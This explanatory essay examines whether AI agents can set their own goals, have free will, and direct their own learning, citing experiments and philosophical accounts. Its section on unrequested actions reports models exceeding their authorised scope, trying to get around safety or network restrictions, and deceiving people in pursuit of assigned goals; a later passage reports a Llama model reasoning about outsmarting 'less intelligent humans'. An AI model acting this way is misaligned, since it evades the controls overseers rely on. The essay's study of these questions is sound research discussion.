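*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which an agent selected tasks, carried them out and corrected its own mistakes while the user was away. The session began when the software sent an automatic message that the user had been gone for more than 30 minutes. The agent then drew on built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement, under a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance. It chose the particular jobs within a mandate, since the designers had decided when it would act and what sort of work it could do.

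Even a very vague prompt can serve as a mandate. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an open-ended agent sets its own immediate goals, but always within the constraints of its implementation or system prompt, even if the prompt only tells it to "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much more freedom. For about twelve weeks, they ran on the open internet with lasting memories, a limited budget for computing and no assigned tasks. A timer activated them periodically. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, compiled its essays into a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5.

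At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their software's default prompt described each agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals". In late April the researchers replaced this description with "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate any emergent change from the effect of the new wording. Their measure also exaggerates spontaneity, because it counts a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes, even if the timer had just woken the agent.

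Sami's book was still a task chosen within a mandate. Nobody suggested the book, but the researchers had built the agents to try to stay in operation, which takes money. No agent earned enough to keep itself running, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding the ones it must solve to survive, which is a gap between the lower and upper steps of the ladder.

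An investigator can test the influence of timers and invitations by varying them separately. For example, the same timer could wake the agent with only the time of day, with explicit permission to do nothing, or with encouragement to explore. A project that appears only after the encouragement is a response to it. If the agent takes up the same project in all three versions, the prompt is less likely to be the source, though training may be.

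### Actions that nobody requested

During assigned work, agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for or that they were told not to do. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went outside its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to bypass the software that reviews its actions, even when OpenAI had deliberately made this possible and it was the only way to complete the task.

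Sol's result is good evidence that it would exceed its authority to finish a job, but not that it had a goal of its own, because OpenAI supplied the job and Sol exceeded its authority to get it done. Astra's result doesn't show a lack of initiative either, because an agent can show initiative without exceeding its authority. The bakery's agent, for example, could find the double charge and draft the complaint while staying within its permissions.

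Fourie uses the term "instrumental goals" for goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach the one it was given. He cites a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model tried to deceive people while pursuing its assigned goal. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Opus 5, the model tried to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. Anthropic judged that these attempts were also aimed at completing the user's task and not at "any independent goal". However, looking for broken rules can miss independent goals, because an agent could also pursue one through actions that its permissions allow.

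A subgoal matters to an agent only because of the task it serves, so an investigator can test for one by changing the task. Suppose an agent repairing a program seeks access to a second server that nobody mentioned. If it wants access only for the repair, it should stop seeking it when the investigator provides an easier way to make the repair or cancels the job. If it keeps seeking access in both cases, and also does so during unrelated work under differently worded prompts, the repair no longer explains its behaviour. The investigator would still have to rule out a habit from training, for example by blocking the usual route. An agent acting from habit would probably repeat the same failed attempt, whereas one that wanted access for its own sake should look for another route, even if its assigned work suffered.

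## Whether a system's goals are its own, and whether it could have free will

A sceptic could argue that an AI system's goals are never its own, because they must come from its designers, its training or its prompt. This argument would apply even to an agent that kept returning to a project that no request could explain.

The objection relies on the idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives an example: it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores, because people prescribe what the rover does, however well it does it.

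People didn't choose their first goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and a fear of falling, and parents, teachers and friends supplied much of the rest. Christian List similarly argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's personality and preferences. Judges enforce contracts without asking whether the people who signed them controlled how their own characters formed.

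A goal can be an agent's own even if somebody else deliberately put it there. Developers, unlike evolution, give a system goals to suit their own purposes, but breeders did the same when they gave sheepdogs the urge to herd, and a sheepdog that herds is still doing what it wants. Parents try to make their children honest, and we still consider a grown woman's honesty her own. We would feel differently if her employer had secretly implanted a craving for overtime, probably because she could examine her honesty as she grew up and keep or reject it, while the craving bypassed her judgement. Whether a goal is an agent's own therefore seems to depend less on where it came from than on whether the agent can now examine it and keep or reject it.

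Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil instead call an agent's behaviour authentic if it reflects what that particular agent has experienced and learned. In 2024 they concluded that language models weren't yet agents in this sense, but that adding memory and planning might make them so. Two copies of a coding agent that kept notes at different companies for a year would partly meet this requirement, because each would work differently as a result of its own past. But their methods would be more clearly their own than their goals, since both might still be doing whatever their users asked.

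### Endorsing a goal, revising it and having something at stake

Harry Frankfurt's account of free will offers one way for a goal to become an agent's own. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Frankfurt distinguishes a desire to do something from a desire about one's desires. A "second-order volition" is a desire for a particular desire to move you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that craving to move him, so when he takes the drug his will isn't free. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him a "wanton".

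Language models readily say that they approve of their goals, but this is weak evidence because training shaped their statements as well as their behaviour. A more informative test is whether the approval affects what the model does. If an agent says it would rather be accurate than flattering, an investigator could let it edit its standing instructions and see whether it adds a safeguard against flattery and keeps the safeguard when users complain. An agent that talks about accuracy but never acts to protect it may be closer to a wanton.

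A developer could also train a model to have a desire and to approve of it. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt says a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". He adds that a person can feel the lack of this freedom when he realises that the match between the two "is not his own doing but only a happy chance". That counts against a model whose desire and approval came from the same training, but it also counts against a person brought up both to be honest and to value honesty. If the two cases differ, it is because the person can restore the match when it fails, for example by breaking a habit of telling small lies. A model would have to show that it could do something similar.

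The ability to revise goals matters for the same reason. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) distinguish acting for one's own reasons from being able to reason about those reasons, and they think free will requires both. An agent with fixed weights can't retrain itself during use, though it may be able to change its notes or instructions. An agent that drops a goal whenever a user objects is merely obedient, so an investigator could present good and bad arguments for dropping the goal, with equal insistence, and see whether only the good ones change what the agent does in later sessions. The agent would judge the arguments by standards it got from training, but people also start with standards they got from others.

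Like the enactivists, *Naturalizing relevance realization* traces an organism's reasons for acting to its need to keep itself alive. That need doesn't explain which of the organism's goals are its own. An unwilling addict also needs to stay alive, yet he regards his craving as alien, and a soldier may fully endorse a goal that will kill him. A stake in survival therefore bears more on whether a system has moral status than on whether its goals are its own.

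### List's three conditions for free will

An agent could endorse its goals and still have no choice about what to do. List proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities means having more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control means that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

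A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that language models have goals. If he is right, they fail the first.

List defines causal control by what would happen if things were different. Someone's intention to vote yes causes her to raise her arm if she wouldn't raise it without the intention, and would raise it with the intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is a worse explanation, because she would also have raised her arm in many slightly different states. For a coding agent, an investigator would check whether changing its goal systematically changes its actions, and whether changing low-level details without changing the goal makes little difference.

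List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we explain its behaviour best by treating it as an agent that makes choices. Such an explanation assumes that the agent had options. If we ask why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping, we suppose that it could have stopped. The thermostat fails this test more clearly than a chess computer does. List rules out the chess computer because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its play equally well, but he admits in a footnote that this conclusion may be too hasty, since the rule might have to mention the objective the computer is maximising.

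List takes this method from Daniel Dennett but departs from him in two ways. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour the method successfully predicts, whereas List treats successful explanation only as evidence of a real capacity. List also holds that free will requires alternative possibilities, which Dennett sometimes considered unnecessary. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could "do no other". Dennett thought Luther acted freely although he had no alternative. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, but could take it only by abandoning his values.

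List suggests that we may attribute free will to an AI system if it is too complex to explain in any other practical way. But what is practical depends on the investigators' tools. If researchers learned to trace every decision of a coding agent through its network, it would be strange to conclude that the agent had lost its free will. List can reply that only the evidence for free will would have changed. If so, complexity by itself should count for little, and the direct test of causal control should count for more.

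List's conditions don't require initiative. He compares a self-driving car waiting for a destination to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. An agent could therefore act freely while carrying out a task someone else chose. List doesn't require consciousness either, and he leaves open whether any current system has free will.

### Martela's claim about existing agents

Frank Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, arguing that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act already have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied List's three conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's drones. He concluded that both meet the conditions,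 and that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

List agrees with much of this but dislikes the word "functional". Martela contrasts functional free will with physical free will, which could make the functional kind sound inferior. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that could be superior.

The fictional drone illustrates the conditions but can't show that any existing machine meets them. Voyager is better evidence, though predicting its behavior may require assuming only that it has goals. List would reply that explaining an action by a goal already assumes a choice between options. If so, calling the agent free adds little to calling it goal-directed until somebody tests causal control. The evidence for control is still incomplete. In their maze experiments, for example, Arghal and colleagues could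 read the goal's position from a model's activity but couldn't establish that this information guided its moves.

### Determinism and the random seed

A program that follows fixed rules seems to have no alternatives, because its present state determines what it does next. According to List, almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey thought that free will is compatible with determinism. Some of them drop the requirement that a free agent have alternative possibilities, but List keeps it and so has to explain how a deterministic system could have them.

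He argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a woman in a café wants a hot drink and likes tea and coffee equally. *M* is this state of her beliefs and desires. Her brain could be in either of two physical states, *p*₁ or *p*₂, which differ in the activity of a few neurons. Both realise *M*, but the laws of physics lead from *p*₁ to ordering tea and from *p*₂ to ordering coffee.

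If *f*(*p*) is the action that follows from physical state *p*, the two kinds of possibility are:

Physically possible from *p*₁: { *f*(*p*₁) } = { tea }

Possible for the agent in *M*: { *f*(*p*) : *p* realises *M* } = { tea, coffee }

Nothing in this model is random. Only one action is possible given a complete physical description, but two are possible given only a description of what she wants and believes.

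A language model can work the same way. Suppose a coding agent must choose between patching a faulty function and rewriting it. Its fixed weights give "patch" a probability of 0.6 and "rewrite" a probability of 0.4. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "patch" if the number is below 0.6. The number comes from a formula that produces a random-looking sequence, determined entirely by a starting value called the seed. The agent patches the function if the seed gives 0.37, but rewrites it if a different seed gives 0.82.

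If every other detail stays the same, every run with the first seed will produce a patch. On List's account, the agent could still have rewritten the function, because the seed isn't part of what it believes or wants. Some software has no seed because it always picks the most probable word. The alternatives would then have to come from other details that don't change what the agent believes or wants, such as a stray space in a file. If no such detail could change the action, the agent would have no alternative in that situation.

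Several philosophers reject this use of levels. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model using assumptions he thinks List is committed to. In this model, physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. *Compatibilist libertarianism* argues that List doesn't address the traditional free will problem, and that physical information remains relevant to what an agent can do. In the coding example, a critic would say that the seed is still in the machine even if the description omits it.

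The example also shows a tension between List's conditions. The agent's goals and beliefs explain why patching was somewhat more likely, but only the seed explains why it patched the function instead of rewriting it. The openness that gives the agent alternatives therefore seems to reduce its control. The woman in the café has the same problem if a few neurons determine whether she chooses tea or coffee.

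List could reply that control begins once the agent has formed an intention. If the agent writes down a plan to patch the function, that plan may govern the next hundred steps whatever random numbers the software draws. That reasonably explains how the agent controls the work, but the random seed still determined which plan it made. The problem is smaller when the agent's reasons strongly favor one option. If patching had a probability of 0.999, those reasons would explain nearly everything about the choice, though the alternative would be very unlikely.

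### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks a draw of this kind could never be a choice. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent has to recognise its actions as its own, so that it can justify, regret or disown them. Its thoughts also have to mean something to the agent itself. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will that matters for responsibility, and argues that language models lack it.

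His argument depends on the difference between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. When someone looks outside and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about a dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people designed the thermometer and can read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's meaning intrinsic and the reading's meaning derived, and he considers the meaning of language models' output derived too.

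One of his reasons is that models learn statistical relations between words, and Keshet argues that manipulating symbols by such rules doesn't produce understanding. He thinks adding images or sound helps only a little, because models still rely mostly on associations from text. Another reason is the random draw, because in his view "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He extends this to reasoning models, arguing that although a model may write out several solutions and choose the most common one, it doesn't thereby recognise the competing reasons or endorse a conclusion.

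Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but a random step doesn't show that the rest of the process involves no choice. Before the software draws a number, the weights have already turned information about the code into a strong or weak preference for patching it. The draw is also optional, since the software can always take the most probable word. Removing the draw wouldn't satisfy him, so his case has to rest on intentionality and commitment.

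His account of training is also out of date for current agents. He writes that training conditions a model on correct earlier words and never uses sampling. That is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A coding agent also gets the result of running its program, and that result doesn't depend on what people usually write about programs. Statistical relations between words in human writing are therefore no longer the model's only source of information, although Keshet could answer that the result reaches the model only as more text.

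The evidence on derived meaning is mixed. Nobody designed the Othello model's internal representation of the board, and it existed before researchers learned to read it, so it doesn't depend on outside interpretation as a thermometer's display does. But this doesn't show that the board means anything to the model. Functionalists define mental states by what they do. Keshet replies that the right functional organisation isn't enough, but he doesn't give a test for what else is needed, so further evidence about what models represent is unlikely to change his conclusion.

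Commitment is easier to test. Keshet points out that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. An investigator could have an agent that keeps lasting notes promise a colleague not to change a file, then give it a later job that it could finish fastest by changing that file. Keeping the promise would be evidence of commitment, and so would breaking it for a good reason and telling the colleague without being asked. Existing results give Keshet some support, since agents that inherited a badly managed investment fund often stated the right goal while acting on another. If agents passed this test reliably, that would weaken his claim that models can't treat their own statements as binding, though he could still call their behaviour a simulation.

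Keshet accepts that free will doesn't require indeterminism, so a fixed seed doesn't rule it out on his view, just as it doesn't on List's. He requires an agent to respond to reasons and to regard its actions as its own. Coding agents often respond to reasons in the ordinary sense. For example, if the user mentions that a function is due for deletion next week, a capable agent will probably patch it instead of rewriting it. Keshet denies that this counts as recognising a reason as a reason. To make that a factual claim, he would have to say how an agent that recognised reasons would behave differently, or what would differ inside it.

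### Mitchell's biological account

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell offers an explanation of how meaning could become intrinsic. He and Henry Potter start with a bacterium swimming towards food. The chemical it detects means something good to the bacterium because ancestors that swam towards it were more likely to survive. The meaning belongs to the whole organism, since the organism is what survives or dies.

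Potter and Mitchell use this idea to explain how an organism itself can cause its actions, even though its surroundings, parts or atoms might seem to fully explain them. They give eight criteria, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to a coding agent that keeps notes.

| Criterion | What it requires | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary that the system works to maintain | No: people maintain the hardware |
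| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by rebuilding themselves | Yes, but passively, as stored files |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that begins inside the system | Little: a message or timer starts each run |
| Holistic integration | Parts that make sense only as parts of the whole | Partly: the network is highly integrated, but users can swap the model or the tools |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physical details that don't fix the next state | No, if the seed is fixed and the hardware works properly |
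| Multiple realisability | Patterns that have the same effect despite differences in detail | Yes: differently worded requests can lead to the same plan |
| Historicity | A structure shaped by past successes and failures | Yes, through training and to some extent through notes |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system | Doubtful: it can fail at a job without being worse off |

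Mitchell, unlike List and Keshet, thinks free will requires indeterminacy. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the physical world isn't deterministic, because physical quantities don't have infinitely precise values. In chaotic systems, including brains, tiny differences grow until the present state no longer determines the future. Computer simulations, by contrast, reliably give the same result from the same starting conditions, so a program with a fixed seed lacks the openness that Potter and colleagues find in organisms.

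An engineer could easily supply that openness by replacing the seed with a device that measures radioactive decay. Nothing would then determine in advance whether the agent patched the function, but the agent wouldn't gain any control, and nobody watching it would notice a difference. Potter and colleagues would probably agree, because they deny that adding randomness makes an agent free. They think the important question is how an organism controls what happens when so many things are physically possible.

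Potter and Mitchell require indeterminacy because they think that otherwise the lowest-level details would be the only causes. But they also argue that a pattern of brain activity causes an action if changing the pattern changes the action, but changing the neural details without changing the pattern doesn't. That reasoning seems to work just as well in a deterministic system. It closely resembles List's test of causal control, which a coding agent could pass with a fixed seed.

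The argument from history and survival is stronger. Training gives a model a history of success and failure, and the model has its dispositions partly because they were rewarded. But the reward measured what the developer wanted, and a low score was not bad for the model in the way that starvation is bad for a bacterium. The sheepdog's breeders also selected for what they wanted, but the dog has a body to keep alive as well as an urge to herd. Potter and Mitchell don't claim that only living things can be agents, and in an excerpt from his book *Free Agents*, Mitchell (2023) considers software that acts in simulated environments. By their criteria, an agent that had to pay for its own computing or shut down for good would be a much better candidate than a coding agent.

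### Which disagreements evidence could settle

List, Keshet and Mitchell could agree on everything the coding agent would do with each seed and still disagree about whether it was free. The seeded agent couldn't have done otherwise if that means a different action was possible with every physical detail held fixed, but it could have if that means its beliefs and desires left another action open. We can't determine by experiment which meaning to use, or whether free will requires thoughts that mean something to the agent or a stake in its own survival, though evidence could show whether a particular system has such a stake.

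Whether an agent's goals control its actions is a factual question, and a more conclusive version of the maze experiments could help answer it. Researchers can vary the random seed and measure how often the agent's reasons lead to the same action. They can also test whether an agent's approval of a goal changes its later behaviour and whether it reconsiders a goal for good reasons. Success on these tests would strengthen the case for free will in List's sense and weaken some of Keshet's objections, but it wouldn't meet Mitchell's requirement that outcomes matter to the system itself.

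The choice of definition doesn't settle who is responsible for what an AI system does. Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from developers to AI agents as the agents gain freedom, although he accepts that free will isn't enough for responsibility. Keshet holds the designers, companies and users responsible. List thinks that a responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thought. He considers it plausible that great apes have free will, but he doesn't think this makes them morally responsible. Likewise, a coding agent that met his three conditions for free will could freely delete a company's records without being to blame.

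## Judging self-directed learning: choosing what to learn and keeping it

An agent must learn from what happens to it if it is to revise a goal for good reasons or become different from other copies of the same model. The most demanding kind of learning is self-directed, in which the learner chooses what to learn, practises it, checks its own progress and retains the result. Someone teaching herself the guitar decides to work on chord changes, practises them, listens for whether they are getting smoother, and can still play them next week. An AI system may do one of these things well while people do the others for it.

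Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that people direct nearly all of an AI system's learning and that a model learns "essentially nothing" once deployed. Engineers choose the data and the rewards, decide the order of the training stages, and build a new model when the old one no longer suits its surroundings. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can bang it about, watch another child use it or follow a parent's instructions, and can switch between these without anybody planning it. Dupoux and colleagues are mostly right about the weights of deployed models, but their claim fits some of the four parts of self-directed learning much better than others.

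### Choosing what to practise

Some machines could pick their own practice long before chatbots existed. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, sets out the hypothesis that curiosity draws people and animals towards activities in which they are improving. A robot can follow the same rule if its designers give it an internal reward proportional to its learning progress, the recent fall in its prediction error:

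learning progress = earlier error − latest error

Suppose a robot can spend its time on three tasks, and has just finished a round of practice on each.

| Task | Earlier error | Latest error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the static on a television | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Predicting where a ball rolls when pushed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Predicting that a wall stays where it is | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

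A robot rewarded for surprise would watch the static forever, because its predictions there never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) recommends rewarding improvement for this reason. Under this learning-progress rule, the robot plays with the ball until its prediction error levels off, then moves on because the reward falls. It should still try the other tasks now and then, because a task it makes no progress on today may only require a skill it hasn't acquired yet.

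Oudeyer describes an experiment in which choosing its own goals helped a robot learn. The humanoid robot couldn't reach a ball, but it could use a joystick to move a toy crane that could push the ball. Rewarding the robot only for moving the ball would have failed, because random arm movements almost never work the joystick in the right way. The researchers instead let the robot set itself many goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing the joystick, and practise whichever brought the most progress. It learned to control its hand, which led it to the joystick and then to the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

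*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls agents "autotelic" if they generate their own goals and learning signals. It defines a goal as a representation of an outcome together with a function that measures progress towards it. An agent that fully sets its own goals therefore also decides what counts as reaching them.

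Few language-model agents both choose what to learn and keep what they have learned. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model 25,000 goals in a simulated zoo described in text, such as picking up an object or growing a lion. About 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water for the plants. The agent estimated its chance of success at each goal and mostly practised the goals where this estimate had changed most since an earlier point. It counted drops in the estimate as well as rises, so it also went back to skills it was losing. After 500,000 rounds of practice, this was the only method to reach 90% success in every category of goal without human help in grouping the goals. With such help, including a separate group for the impossible goals, a simpler method learned faster. The agent chose which goals to practise,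 but the researchers wrote the list of goals and the test of success.

Larger models can invent goals in words, though usually because they are prompted or designed to. The Minecraft agent Voyager, which Martela credits with free will, explores by following a curriculum that the model writes in response to a prompt, according to *Is this machine playing?* (2026). The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* proposes its own tasks because its designers made task generation a separate stage.

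### A model that sets itself problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) went further by having one model write problems and learn from solving them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and software runs the program to find the correct output. The model then has to work out the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The process can begin with a single program that returns whatever it receives.

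The model earns a reward for each correct answer, and another for setting a useful problem. To work out the second reward, the software has the model attempt the problem several times and finds its success rate, *s*:

reward for setting the problem = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the model always or never solves gets no reward, because there is little to learn from it. Otherwise, the reward is highest for problems that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts at a problem, the reward would be 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven.

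This reward differs from one for learning progress because it measures how hard a problem is at one moment, not whether the model is getting better at it. Suppose the model writes a program that answers "true" or "false" but is too complicated for the model to follow. The model will guess correctly about half the time and earn about 0.5 for setting the problem, even if it never learns anything from it. The training procedure does run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, which excludes random output, the equivalent of television static.

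This practice raised the average score of a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had learned from problems that people had selected. However, "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from human writing in pre-training.

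It is less clear that the model learned to choose good problems. Zhao and colleagues also trained a general-purpose version of the model, whose average rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they rewarded only its answers and prompted it to write problems without training it to do so, its average still reached 45.4, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on training the model to choose problems.

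People also supplied the three types of problem, the reward rule and, most importantly, the checker. Python gives the right answer to any program that runs, so the model can't earn rewards for wrong answers. No comparable checker exists for business plans or essays. Even a reliable checker doesn't guarantee that a model learns only what its developers want. A Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart" other machines and "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

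### Exploring and choosing experiments

Once a system has chosen what to learn, it needs experience that will teach it, and ordinary training can make models worse at finding that experience themselves. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore each of three simulated environments with no assigned task, then measured how many of the important features they found. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on assigned tasks. This is probably because a model rewarded only for completing tasks gains nothing by opening a cupboard the task doesn't mention. The ARC-AGI-3 test makes exploration necessary by leaving out the instructions.

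Researchers gather experience by designing experiments, and the best models already compare well with experts at this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting data for pre-training or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate good judgement from good programming, they limited the model under test to describing experiments and interpreting the results, while a separate coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, did the programming. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip and up to 120 hours in total.

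Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. For each problem, they divided the computing time that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly more efficient than the experts, or more than four times as efficient. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

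Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so models have mainly become faster at reaching good results, which they do by adapting known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component new to the literature in 540 solutions from models. But they found none in the experts' solutions either, so this doesn't show that models are less inventive than people when given 40 hours of computing.

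Directing one's own research includes choosing which problems to work on as well as which experiments to run. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes TasteVal as showing that AI's "ability to self-direct research" has doubled every three months. That goes too far, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and state that they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. The difference seems to matter in Hall and Myers's own test, where the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. His questions are a demanding comparison, so a model could fail to improve on them and still choose reasonably well.

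Other tests support the same conclusion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had agents write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. The agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. A proposal could fail to match because it was ahead of its time, but the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst in blind expert review.

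### Judging progress

In both *Absolute Zero* and TasteVal, people gave the model a reliable way to check its performance. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helped by removing it from four of their problems. The models no longer received a score for each attempt and didn't know how the final score would work. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The comparison is also a little unfair to the model, since the experts had been able to see their scores as they worked.

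The models sensibly made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled what it expected in the final test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to its actual performance. So a current model can create its own measure of progress, but that measure may be unreliable.

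Even with a good measure, a learner has to tell improvement from luck. If a score varies by two points when nothing has changed, a one-point gain is little evidence of improvement. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. This would also be a problem for an agent that practised wherever it seemed to be improving, because a lucky run would look like learning progress.

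Models are better at estimating what will work. When they were given the results of earlier experiments, their predictions of the next score closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. The small agent in the zoo could also judge its own abilities. Gaven and colleagues found that its predicted success rate on goals it had never practised was off by only 0.11 on average. But it learned to make these predictions from a success test the researchers had written.

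### Keeping what it learns

Suppose a coding agent discovers that a company's payment tests fail unless it restarts the database first. The agent could keep this lesson in three places.

| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the harness clears or shortens the context | Start a fresh context |
| Written notes | As long as the agent keeps and consults them | Delete the notes |
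| Weights | As long as that version of the model is in use | Restore the earlier weights |

As with a goal, an investigator can trace the lesson by removing its possible sources one at a time. If the agent still restarts the database in a fresh context but stops when its notes are gone, it learned by writing the lesson in its notes. The investigator should also check the company's files, since the agent may have recorded the lesson in a code comment.

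Deployed agents mainly use the first two methods, as Codex does with its notes. Voyager also saves programs that worked so it can reuse them.

Some deployed models have weights that keep changing, however. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discuss their plans for a company to build agents that never stop learning. Javed cites the code editor Cursor, which keeps updating its code-completion model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the model with all of it at once. This is continual learning, but Cursor decides what the model learns from and when. A single user also can't teach a personal copy something that other users don't need.

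Updating a model after every conversation is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a network already knew. Imagine a tiny model that predicts delivery times in hours using two weights, *a* and *b*:

time = *a* + *b* × *r*

Here *r* is 1 during rush hour and 0 otherwise. So far the model has been trained only on quiet periods, when deliveries take one hour, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Then a rush-hour delivery takes three hours. To correct the prediction, training has to add 2 to *a* + *b*, and the standard procedure divides the change equally, making *a* 2 and *b* 1. The model now predicts rush hour correctly, but its prediction for quiet periods has gone from one hour, which was correct, to two. Training on a large batch with both kinds of delivery would avoid this, which is one reason to pool data from many users. An agent learning from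 its own experience gets only one stream of events, which may not include another quiet delivery for weeks.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His remedy starts by giving each weight its own step size, which determines how far one example can move that weight. If *a* had a tiny step size and *b* a large one, the rush-hour delivery would leave *a* at about 1 and raise *b* to about 2, and both predictions would be right. The algorithm would have to learn these step sizes, because nobody could set them by hand in a large network.

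The other part of the remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error. A network begins with random weights, and Sutton argues that training gradually uses up the variety they provide, leaving the network with less to build on. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shapes the useful ones. This seems to address a different problem from the one in the delivery example, since it helps a network keep learning but doesn't in itself protect what the network already knows.

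Neither Sutton nor Javed claims to have solved forgetting in a large language model. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. They would have to train a new model from scratch. Sutton hopes to combine the methods successfully in the next couple of years.

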